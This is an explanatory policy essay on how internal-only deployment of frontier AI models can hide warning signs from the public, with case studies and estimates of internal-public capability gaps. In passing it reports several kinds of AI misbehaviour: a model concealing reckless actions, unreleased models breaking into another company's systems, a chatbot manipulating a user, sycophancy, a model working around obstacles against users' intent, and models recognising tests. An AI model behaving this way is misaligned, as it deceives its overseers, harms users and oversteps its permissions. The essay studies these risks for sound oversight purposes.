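# Loss of public warning signs when dangerous AI capabilities appear only inside developers

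## The argument and the terms it needs

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, use new models internally before releasing them to anyone else. This internal use lasts weeks or months, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, and developers never release some models to the public. Governments, academics and the public have learned much of what they know about dangerous AI from models that outsiders could use and test. Several researchers and policy writers worry that if alarming abilities or behavior now appear in models that only employees can use, outsiders will not see the incidents and leaps in ability that might have prompted them to act.

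The worry is that the public won't know how far AI has come if developers use their powerful models only in private. Private use can also do harm directly, for instance when a spy steals the model or an employee misuses it. Much of the literature treats both problems at once, but either can occur without the other. A developer could prevent all direct harm and still leave the public ignorant of how far AI has come, or tell the public everything and still have the model stolen.

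### From training to release

A frontier model, meaning one near the limit of what current AI can do, starts as a neural network that the developer trains on a huge body of text. Further rounds of training turn it into a usable assistant. During training, the developer saves copies, called snapshots, and may keep a "helpful-only" version that lacks safeguards and complies with any request. Staff can therefore use an early snapshot while training continues, and there may be no single day on which "the model" comes into existence.

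Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long technical report published with the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, describes how the model moved from training to internal deployment and then to restricted release. Signs during training pointed to very strong general abilities, and for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behavior before letting staff use it widely, to get some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems. Employees got an early version on February 24, 2026, the step called internal deployment. Testing then showed that the model could, without human help, find and exploit "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. In April, Anthropic announced a restricted release, in which a small number of partners who maintain important software would have access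 for defensive security work only.

Public release, when outside users in general can access the model, did not follow. In *Beware delaying public deployment*, published in mid-2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project counted four months of internal use without a public release. Other models take other routes, since a developer can skip restricted release or stop at any stage.

Definitions of internal deployment differ. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available for access or use exclusively by the organization that develops it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be in operation, doing tasks and producing value, which separates internal deployment from development. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues,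 2026) uses a broader definition, because a narrow one leaves out models that do safety-critical work inside the company while also being on sale. It counts any model that does "privileged tasks" within a developer, such as AI research, safety research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model.

The wider definition is sensible for writing disclosure rules, but the narrow one better suits an argument about lost warning signs, because outsiders can still observe something about a model that is on sale. The narrow definition is still an imperfect fit. Kwon and Casper point out that a company may run a model internally with fewer safeguards than the public version has, and with permission to change code or launch training runs. Customers who use the public version learn something about the model's abilities but very little about how it behaves with those permissions.

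### Three kinds of warning sign

An incident is an event in which a model does harm, or comes close to it, in real use. A capability jump is a rise in what models can do that is clearly larger than expected from the earlier trend. Sometimes a tester builds an artificial situation and the model does something troubling in it, such as deceiving the tester or trying to disable a monitor. Such a test need not harm anyone, and its value as a warning depends on how far the behavior would carry over to real use.

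With Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw both a jump in capability and something close to incidents. The company judged the model's gains to be above its own previous trend and attributed them to causes other than AI-driven research. It concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but was less confident in that conclusion than for any earlier model. Staff also saw the model take reckless measures to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, apparently hide that it had done so, as Anthropic reported in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, says Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviors emerged only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. Long-running tasks on a live network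 were hard to reproduce in a test. Test results therefore cannot simply replace what employees or customers learn by using a model.

Secrecy affects some of these signs more than others. A jump in capability will probably become public eventually if the developer releases the model or a successor, and it may then look bigger because the public sees several internal steps at once. AI Futures Project counts this against delaying release, arguing that society prepares better for continuous improvement than for a sudden leap. A reader who thinks that only a shock will move governments might count it in favor of delay. Outsiders can reproduce a troubling test result once they have the model, unless later training has removed the behavior. An incident inside a company is the most likely to stay hidden permanently. If an early snapshot deletes something it should not have, and the developer fixes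 the fault before release, no outsider will ever come across it.

### The premises and what would falsify them

The argument runs as follows.

1. Dangerous capabilities and behaviors appear first in internally used models.
2. Most public warning signs arise because outsiders use or test a model.
3. Governments and the public respond mainly to signs they can see.

Therefore, when a model becomes dangerous during internal use, the response comes late or not at all.

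The response comes "late" if the developer eventually releases the model, and the delay is then roughly the internal–public gap, a matter of months on most accounts. "Not at all" requires that the developer keep the model private indefinitely or that the catastrophe happen before release. The words "most" and "mainly" also make this an argument about likelihood, so a single counterexample does not refute it.

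A model exists inside the company before it exists anywhere else, so it is trivially true that its dangerous capabilities appear there first. The claim is informative only if people inside also discover the danger first, or would if they looked. One reason to expect this, given by Acharya and Delaney in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, is that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, the fields where the risks are highest. The claim would be false if most of the serious surprises turned up after release, when a far larger and more varied group of users tries things that no employee thought of. It would also stop being true if developers released models before using them for their own research, which AI Futures Project recommends for models nearly able to automate that research. Mythos Preview supports the claim, but it is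 only one model.

Kwon and Casper state most clearly the idea that public warnings depend on outside use. A model's release is itself a signal, and a model on the market also produces user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal deployment, they write, "generates no such signals", and information leaves the company only when the company chooses to disclose it. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages on Mythos Preview, a model it had declined to make generally available. The public is therefore not always left without information about such models, but it still depends on the company's choice to disclose it.

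This premise would be false if a count showed that most public warning signs came from other sources, such as developers' own reports, leaks, compulsory filings, or harm outside the company. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing internally, one of them unreleased, had broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, which had detected the intrusion itself. Hugging Face was a victim, not a user or tester of the unreleased model, so this kind of warning sign can appear without a release.

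The premise about visible signs could fail in two opposite ways. First, officials might act on what they learn privately. AI Futures Project lists two cases from 2026 in which the US government held models back from public deployment, through export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable and restrictions on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Whatever its reasons, the government did not wait for the public to use the models and become alarmed. Second, even visible signs might achieve nothing. *Will there be warning shots?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, dismisses as fantasy the idea that a large enough shock would make the world act sensibly, and describes the response to existing signs as closer to no response than to a bad one. If that is right, hiding a warning makes little difference, since people would have done little about it anyway.

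### Where the argument came from

Nobody seems to have set out all three premises together at the start. An early version appeared in October 2024, after California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had disagreed about the bill, but in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) they argued together that democratic deliberation about AI is impossible when the public, and even many experts, do not know what companies are building. An uninformed public could pass clueless laws, or pass none when some were needed. They proposed that a developer tell the public when it first observes a major new capability, without saying how it achieved it. A government body could make the announcement without naming the company.

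In January 2025, developers' safety policies centered on testing AI models before public release. METR, which evaluates models for dangerous capabilities, argued that month in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that this approach suits cars and toys, where the buyer bears most of the risk, but fits AI badly. A model can do harm while still inside the company. Thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model itself can pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research. Testing a model only before its public release comes too late to prevent harm during earlier internal use.

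METR's post introduces the warning-sign argument in a remark about secrecy, where it says the public has a right to understand what is going on "so they can give input or prepare". Its example is image generation. People are harder to fool if they know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene, because they can then distrust suspicious images. The argument is more about preparation than alarm, and METR supported it with analogies rather than a record of cases. In footnotes, METR conceded that responsible disclosure need not mean immediate disclosure, just as security researchers do not announce a software flaw the moment they find it, and that keeping a model's existence secret provides some protection.

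Apollo Research, which also evaluates models, connected secrecy to the speed of progress in its April 2025 primer, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Stix and colleagues observed that for a decade outsiders could watch AI capabilities improve and roughly extrapolate, which gave them some chance to prepare. Automated AI research, in which AI models do the work of developing better ones, could end that. As a rough calculation, they supposed that better algorithms currently cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold each year, and that an internal AI system raises this to ninefold. Two successive threefold gains make a ninefold gain, so a year of progress at the old pace would take six months. Outsiders without access would see none of it until release.

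Their second step, which bears most directly on warning signs, is that this acceleration could come from software alone. A developer would not need to build large new data centers, whose construction had until then given outsiders a clue that something was happening. They concluded that an "intelligence explosion" inside a company "may not produce any externally visible warning shots". They found a few signs that companies were already keeping models private for long periods, including the six months OpenAI had GPT-4 before releasing it, but acknowledged that public evidence was scarce. The case rests mainly on incentives, because a company that can automate its own researchers may earn more by keeping its best model than by selling it, and would rather not inform competitors. Stix and colleagues proposed that developers share capability evaluations with selected staff and government agencies,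 which would alert officials but not the public.

Kokotajlo went further the same month in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a capability three to nine months after it first existed, and predicted that their leaders would keep AGI secret for longer while using it to build stronger systems. The leaders would do so because they feared a public backlash, competitors racing harder, and enemies shutting the project down. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their concerns to take seriously.

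Kokotajlo had earlier opposed openness, fearing it would set off a race, but gave several reasons for changing position. Kokotajlo had overlooked the middle ground between publishing a model outright and hiding it, and had underrated the danger of concentrating power in a few hands, where even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse it. Kokotajlo also argued that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that foreign governments would find out anyway. The Manhattan Project, the American program to build the atomic bomb, stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. If that pattern holds, secrecy deprives the domestic public of warning and gains little against the adversary. Kokotajlo proposed public scores for a company's best internal models, published safety arguments open to comment, and monitored access for at least ten thousand outside researchers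 to every model in internal use. Kokotajlo conceded that bad actors would learn some things sooner, and expressed more confidence in the diagnosis than in the remedies. Anthropic's detailed report on Mythos Preview a year later runs against the prediction that companies would stay silent, but Anthropic judged that the model still fell short of its own researchers, so the report doesn't show what a company would do with AGI.

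Kokotajlo's group has since put more weight on direct use of models. Its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, published in July 2026, describes access to the models themselves as perhaps the most important form of transparency, and evaluation results as much less informative. If that is right, even a candid report on a private model would replace only part of what public release provides.

The main opposing view is that a developer's staff still see the warning signs and can report them to evaluators and regulators through the confidential channels that Charnock and colleagues recommend. Staff may also act on the signs better than the public would, because they know the model best and can hold it back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

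## How a warning sign gets from an AI model to the public

Several steps must all succeed before a model's troubling behavior becomes a public warning. The behavior has to occur, and someone has to notice it, recognize that it matters and disclose it. Others then have to confirm it, and the public or officials have to pay attention. Internal deployment makes most of these steps harder, especially disclosure and confirmation, but it can make noticing the behavior easier.

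### The chain for internal and public models

A behavior that occurs once in a million uses will probably not appear until people have used the model a great deal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas public models process billions a day. A model can behave well throughout a small test and still give out dangerous information after release. The public also uses a model differently. A developer's employees ask it to write code and run experiments, while customers also ask it about their marriages and business ideas.

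A developer is better placed than a user to notice a warning sign, because it can log every session and read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, while a user sees only their own conversations. Not every developer does this. The essay *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* advises outsiders to assume, unless a company says otherwise, that it cannot see all the ways its staff use its models. When a company does monitor internal use, a model inside it may be better watched than one on sale. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI ran a monitor over tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months, and the monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported, plus incidents they had not.

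Someone who sees a behavior may not recognize that it matters. Stix and colleagues expect companies to learn about their systems largely by using them at work, a practice called "dogfooding", and to find many safety problems only after something has failed. An engineer who hits a failure while doing other work may treat it as a bug, fix it and move on. More kinds of people see how a public model behaves, and a psychiatrist or a worried parent may notice something in a conversation that an engineer would not.

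The biggest difference is in disclosure. A user can post a screenshot in a minute, but employees have more to lose. Some OpenAI staff interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) would speak only anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Developers also have reasons to stay silent. They want to keep information from competitors, and Charnock and colleagues note that admitting a model works with little human oversight could attract scrutiny.

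Disclosing flaws in public models is also difficult. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products and found that only three accept anonymous reports and nine allow public disclosure. One form has seven fields and another has 53. Many researchers did not know that some of the systems existed, and organizations that receive a report rarely pass it on, even when the same flaw affects several companies' models. This confusion is one reason people instead post jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) on social media, which may be irresponsible but does make the flaws public.

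Outsiders can check a report about a public model by trying the model themselves. When strange screenshots from Microsoft's Bing chatbot spread in February 2023, Willison (2023), in *Bing*, judged that one was probably genuine rather than a prank, because it matched other users' examples and its poster had an ordinary comment history. Several people had also used different methods to extract nearly the same hidden instructions from the chatbot. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, could not reproduce the reported behavior with identical prompts, but succeeded by following up on another user's post. Nobody outside the company can test an internal model this way. Staff may also struggle to reproduce its behavior, since Kwon and Casper expect internal systems to change continuously, without the fixed versions that customers demand.

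Whether anyone notices a warning sign depends on who can observe the model, and release adds several groups of observers. Users see how it behaves in ordinary life and over long conversations, but cannot tell how common a fault is. Independent researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times and measure how often it goes wrong. Competitors can test a rival's model and have a commercial reason to point out its faults. Journalists collect scattered cases and persuade insiders to talk. Courts can make a company hand over documents, but only after someone with a claim has sued. Only journalists and courts have much chance of learning about a model that is never released, and they can start only after a leak or after someone has been harmed.

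### What the number of users changes

A small calculation shows how much the number of users matters. Its figures are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose a behavior turns up in one conversation in 1,000, and one in 100 of the people who meet it posts about it. The chance *p* that a single exposure leads to a public report is then 1/100,000. The chance that *n* independent exposures all produce no report is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is

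1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 100,000 exposures this comes to about 63%. With 2,000, as in a modest internal trial, it is about 2%.

Employees seldom publish what they see at work, so the public usually learns of a warning sign inside a company through official disclosure. If the developer has a 60% chance of noticing the behavior and a 30% chance of disclosing what it notices, the public has an 18% chance of learning of it (0.6 × 0.3). About 20,000 public exposures would give the same chance. Disclosure is the less likely step, and a developer that disclosed 90% of what it noticed would raise the chance to 54%, close to the 63% from 100,000 exposures. But a popular product gets far more use than that, and with a million exposures the chance of a report is above 99.99%.

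In real use, some queries are more likely than others to produce a given behavior. Jones and colleagues give each query its own probability when calculating the chance that a behavior occurs at least once, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). A few queries with high probabilities often account for much of the total. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found in an experiment with 25 rewrites of harmful queries that changing the wording shifted the chance of a harmful answer, even though the meaning stayed the same.

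Dependence between exposures can lower the chance of a report even more. If the 100,000 exposures are 1,000 groups of 100 near-identical conversations, and each group in effect counts as one exposure, the chance falls from 63% to about 1%. Uncertainty about *p* also matters. If there is an even chance that ordinary use can trigger the behavior, with *p* at 2/100,000, and an even chance that it never can, the average is still 1/100,000. But the chance of a report from 100,000 exposures is then only 43%, and more use cannot raise it above 50%.

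The developer's chances of noticing a sign and of publishing it are probably linked as well. An alarming behavior is easier to notice than a dull one, but a company may be more reluctant to publish it, in which case 0.3 is too high for the signs that matter most. Dependence does make confirmation more likely, because one striking post prompts other people to try the same thing.

### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

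Microsoft announced a version of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, based on OpenAI's technology, on February 7, 2023, and began admitting people from a waiting list. Willison's collection shows that by February 12 the chatbot was insisting to one user that the year was 2022 and demanding an apology for being contradicted. *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing* (Mollman, 2023) recounts a two-hour conversation on February 14 in which the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

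Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that sessions of 15 or more questions could provoke replies outside its "designed tone". It then announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that it was limiting users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. The problem was discovered about five days after the launch, and this first correction came about ten days after the launch.

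In Roose's column *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it* (The Irish Times, 2023), Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott said most people's test conversations had been shorter and more focused.

But testers had already discovered the problem. On November 23, 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India reported on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). The support representative who answered such posts seemed not to know what the chatbot was (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*). Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that a year of testing in several markets had brought no negative feedback of this kind, but later conceded that his team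 had missed some cases. Other staff evidently knew more, because Bloomberg (2023) reported that Microsoft had spent months adjusting its models to fix aggressive replies.

A user had therefore noticed the behavior and described it on a public page, but it was not recognized as a warning sign. Correction came about twelve weeks after the Indian complaint. The February launch brought in many users with audiences of their own, who produced too many similar examples to dismiss.

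Microsoft could probably also have found the fault without a mass release. Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft executive, described the bad conversations as a handful among about a million tester previews, in WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023). If a handful means five, a random trial of 2,000 people had about a 1% chance of producing one. But the trouble was concentrated in long conversations, and Microsoft's data showed that only about 1% of chats ran to 50 or more messages. A few testers told to keep talking could have found the fault in an afternoon, even if thousands of users having short chats would miss it.

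### OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025

The second case went faster. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company could see by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore found the problem three days after the rollout began and fully reversed the update after about five.

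OpenAI tested the update before launching it. Its automated tests of behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions. Those users liked the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the test results over these impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

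The A/B test suggests that having real users try a model is not enough to reveal a problem. Their reactions were misleading because people enjoy flattery and a thumbs-up records enjoyment. A larger test would have produced more thumbs-up. After the full release, people described the problem in words and showed one another examples, such as the chatbot's view that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential.

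Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the restored version was sycophantic too. The flattery had become a public issue in three days, but the more serious harm to vulnerable people came to light only after months, through the work of reporters and a lawsuit. In March, OpenAI's leaders had received odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. The company had the conversations, but it was not then searching them for signs of psychological distress. The two reporters eventually found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT; nine of them went to hospital and three died. In August the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations.

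In both cases somebody had seen the fault before the full launch, and release mattered mainly because it forced the company to take the fault seriously. Both faults were in the model's manner, so any layperson could spot them and show them in a screenshot. Users would find it much harder to recognize a model's growing skill at AI research, or a weakness it had secretly inserted into code. The cases are good evidence that release speeds up the response to visible misbehavior, but weaker evidence about the dangerous capabilities that worry people most.

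### Finding rare behavior without a release

Developers have since found ways to learn, before release, some of what they once learned only after a public launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method, in which the company takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. It then searches the replacements for bad behavior and counts how often each kind occurs to predict its rate after release. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The method would also have caught a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search.

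Another weakness of laboratory tests is that models often recognize them and may behave better as a result. Replaying real conversations helps with this. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests.

The method cannot measure behaviors rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. In a product that handles a billion messages a day, a behavior at that limit would occur about 5,000 times daily. Some of the method's errors are also large. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* forecast that the calculator trick would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

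Jones and colleagues tried to predict rarer events by extrapolation. They measured the probability that each test query would produce a forbidden answer, and found that the highest probability rises predictably as the number of queries grows. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The method relies on test queries resembling real ones, but Microsoft's short test chats did not resemble real use.

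These techniques weaken the claim that only release can uncover rare behavior, but the developer still decides whether to publish what it finds. OpenAI's method also needs recent public conversations, which a company would gradually run out of if it stopped releasing models. OpenAI has run a version of the method on 120,000 of its own employees' coding sessions, but those don't show how the public would use a model.

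Outside researchers can use the same technique with public data. When OpenAI tried it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. That is accurate enough to be useful, but researchers have to be able to query the new model, so they can't use the technique on models available only inside the developer.

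### Signs that public use cannot reveal

For some behaviors, *p* is zero in public use, so the chance of a public report is zero however many people use the model. The clearest examples are behaviors that require internal permissions no customer can grant. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model doing AI research inside a company could corrupt the data used to train its successor, and users of the public version would see none of this.

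Outsiders do not get the "helpful-only" versions that staff use, which lack safeguards, but they can sometimes get past the safeguards on the public version. Jones and colleagues found that a query the model nearly always refuses may still produce useful instructions if repeated often enough. Users can learn this way that a model has dangerous knowledge, but not how an unrestricted version behaves with access to company tools.

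Very long runs are a different case because what the public can do with a model changes over time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for very long periods failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that existing tests had missed these failures. The model often kept looking for ways around obstacles that would have made earlier models give up. Each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence produced a result its users would not have approved. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards based on these failures, and then restored limited use.

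Customers who give a model short tasks would be unlikely to see failures that appear in long runs. They may see them later, once products allow runs of that length, but by then the developer's staff will probably have moved on to longer ones.

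## How far unreleased models run ahead of public ones

How much warning the public loses depends on how far a developer's unreleased models are ahead of its public ones. With a gap of two weeks, outsiders will see almost everything in time to react, but with a gap of two years, they are studying obsolete models. Developers seldom publish the information needed to measure this gap, and nearly all the existing figures describe Anthropic.

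### Six weeks, or more than four months

The length of Claude Mythos Preview's lead depends on whether it is measured to the model's announcement or to public access. Anthropic staff had the model for at least six weeks before the announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, and during that time outsiders did not know what Anthropic had. AI Futures Project counted four months, up to mid-2026. By then the public had a description of the model but still no access to it, so outsiders had to wait more than four months to test it themselves.

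The starting date, February 24, is also slightly uncertain. AI Futures Project notes that a developer may at first limit a model to one group of employees. A few people may therefore be using it well before most of the staff.

### The gap in points

Anthropic has an index, AECI, for measuring how much better a hidden model is, which a delay in weeks doesn't show. AECI is its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a public score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Both indexes use item response theory, a statistical method familiar from standardized exams, to put the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on one scale. This lets Anthropic score a model that has taken only some of the tests. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.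 Few results link it to Epoch's public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, charted AECI scores for Anthropic's public models and internal snapshots. Later that month, Jacob Brinton used the chart in *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* to calculate the daily gap between internal and public capabilities from late February, when Anthropic's staff received the early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they received an internal model called Model 4. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the rollback of the public model Claude Fable, which left a weaker model as the best Claude on sale. Another variant of the calculation gives 4.5.

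The chart dates each internal model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. That leaves out any earlier use by a small team, so the true lead may be larger. But the choice of period probably inflates the average lead, because the period starts with the arrival of Mythos Preview, an unusually large jump. The average might well be lower for a period that began a few months earlier.

An average also hides how the gap changes over time. The gap widens suddenly when staff get a new model and narrows when the public gets one. A gap of ten points for half the period and zero for the other half would average five, the same as a constant gap of five. The peaks matter most for warning signs, because employees may then see behavior that no public model is yet capable of.

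### From points to months

If public models follow the same path as internal ones, only later, and progress is steady, then

gap in points = lag × rate of progress.

Brinton's 5 points equal about four months of progress at 15.5 points a year (5 ÷ 15.5 = 0.32 years), or about two months at 28.8 points a year.

The slower rate is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured for the best public models since September 2024. The faster one is nearly twice as high, which fits METR's conclusion that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's interval for that speedup runs from 1.3 to 3 times. With a starting rate of 15.5 points a year, that range means 5 points of progress takes between about six weeks and three months.

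The faster rate suits Brinton's period better because all of it falls after October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic's staff were using a model as good as today's best public one roughly two months ago. The public might take longer than that to catch up, because public models would need about four months to reach the level staff have today if they improved only at the slower rate.

Two months is also shorter than the public's wait for Mythos Preview, because a developer can release other models in the meantime. After announcing Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored lower. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that companies announced a capability three to nine months after it first existed. That estimate looks high against these figures, at least for Anthropic. At the faster rate, nine months would be a gap of almost 22 points.

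When progress speeds up, the same lag produces a larger gap. A three-month lag is a gap of 3.9 points at 15.5 points a year and 7.2 points at 28.8, and doubling the rate of progress doubles the gap. A company can therefore leave the public further behind without becoming more secretive. To hold the gap at 5 points while progress doubled, it would have to release its models in half the time. If the pace changes during the lag, the gap is the length of the lag multiplied by the average rate over those months.

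A more recent gap is larger. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026), the post refers to an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, which is 6.9 points above the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 179.4.

| Gap at Anthropic | AECI points | Months at 15.5 points a year | Months at 28.8 points a year |
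|---|---|---|---|
| Brinton's lowest variant | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Brinton's main average | 5.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Brinton, allowing for Fable's rollback | 5.4 | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| December 2026, from Lifland's figures | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.9 |

The last row compares two models at one moment, so it doesn't show a trend. The daily gaps behind Brinton's average must sometimes have been above 5 points and sometimes below. Aaron Staley, replying to Lifland, thought the new score was about what one should expect, since a model would have reached 185 by mid-November if the pace from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 had continued.

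### Model 2 and the choice of yardstick

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described two unreleased models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was much like the Mythos models, and Anthropic did not expect to use it widely even inside the company. But staff were using Model 2 and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, data generation and agentic work (tasks a model carries out by itself over many steps), according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and told Axios it was one of the exploratory models that the company routinely trains without intending to release them.

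Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives two measures of Model 2's lead over Mythos 5, both from the company's document. On AECI, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead, which is about a month of progress at the slower rate and less than three weeks at the faster one. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2 is a minor update by the first measure, but the second suggests a considerable step in the ability that matters most for automated AI research.

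Mowshowitz suspects that AECI understates Model 2's capabilities, because Anthropic wanted the model for internal work and may not have trained it in many general skills. An index that combines hundreds of benchmarks will rise only slightly if a model improves mainly at the few tasks that researchers care about.

Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the research test, 4.5 percentage points higher than the later model, Mythos 5. Some of Model 2's 12.5-point lead may therefore be noise or a quirk of the test. No one can convert that lead into months either, because the scores show no steady trend. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements.

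Both figures compare Model 2 with Mythos 5 rather than with Fable, the model for general customers, so neither is strictly a measure of the gap between internal and public models. Still, someone worried about AI systems speeding up their own development should give more weight to the research test, even though it is noisy. Someone worried about biological weapons would need a different test and might find a different gap.

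Results from public models are another reason not to rely on a single index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie at the top of Epoch's index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on the real tasks, and neither model met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An internal model and a public one with similar index scores could also differ a good deal at a particular job.

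Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. It does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and behave as an assistant. A commenter on Lifland's post concluded from Kaplan's graph that Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 shared the same pretraining. If so, their pretraining loss would be identical, whatever the later training had added.

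The same model can do more for people who spend more computing power on it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much as ordinary users. *AI #132 Part 2* recounts an earlier prediction by Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, that gaps would increasingly take this form. Brundage expected companies to set different computing limits and safety restrictions for themselves than for their customers, but saw no reason for them to build totally different models for internal use. Model 2 is evidence against that last part. The rest of the prediction is a reason to treat AECI gaps as a lower limit on the difference between what insiders and outsiders can do.

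### Other developers

OpenAI's lead can be described only through dates and descriptions, not a comparable score. The company had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. In its account of the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI described the unreleased model involved as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say how much more capable. It has since published its pretraining loss over time, going back to GPT-3.5, but those figures can't be used to calculate a gap like Brinton's because they leave out everything a model learns in later training.

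Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this gap for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or the leading Chinese developers. Anthropic's two-month gap is known because the company publishes risk reports and gave METR access to scores for its internal models. That figure is poor evidence about companies that disclose less, whose gaps could be larger or smaller.

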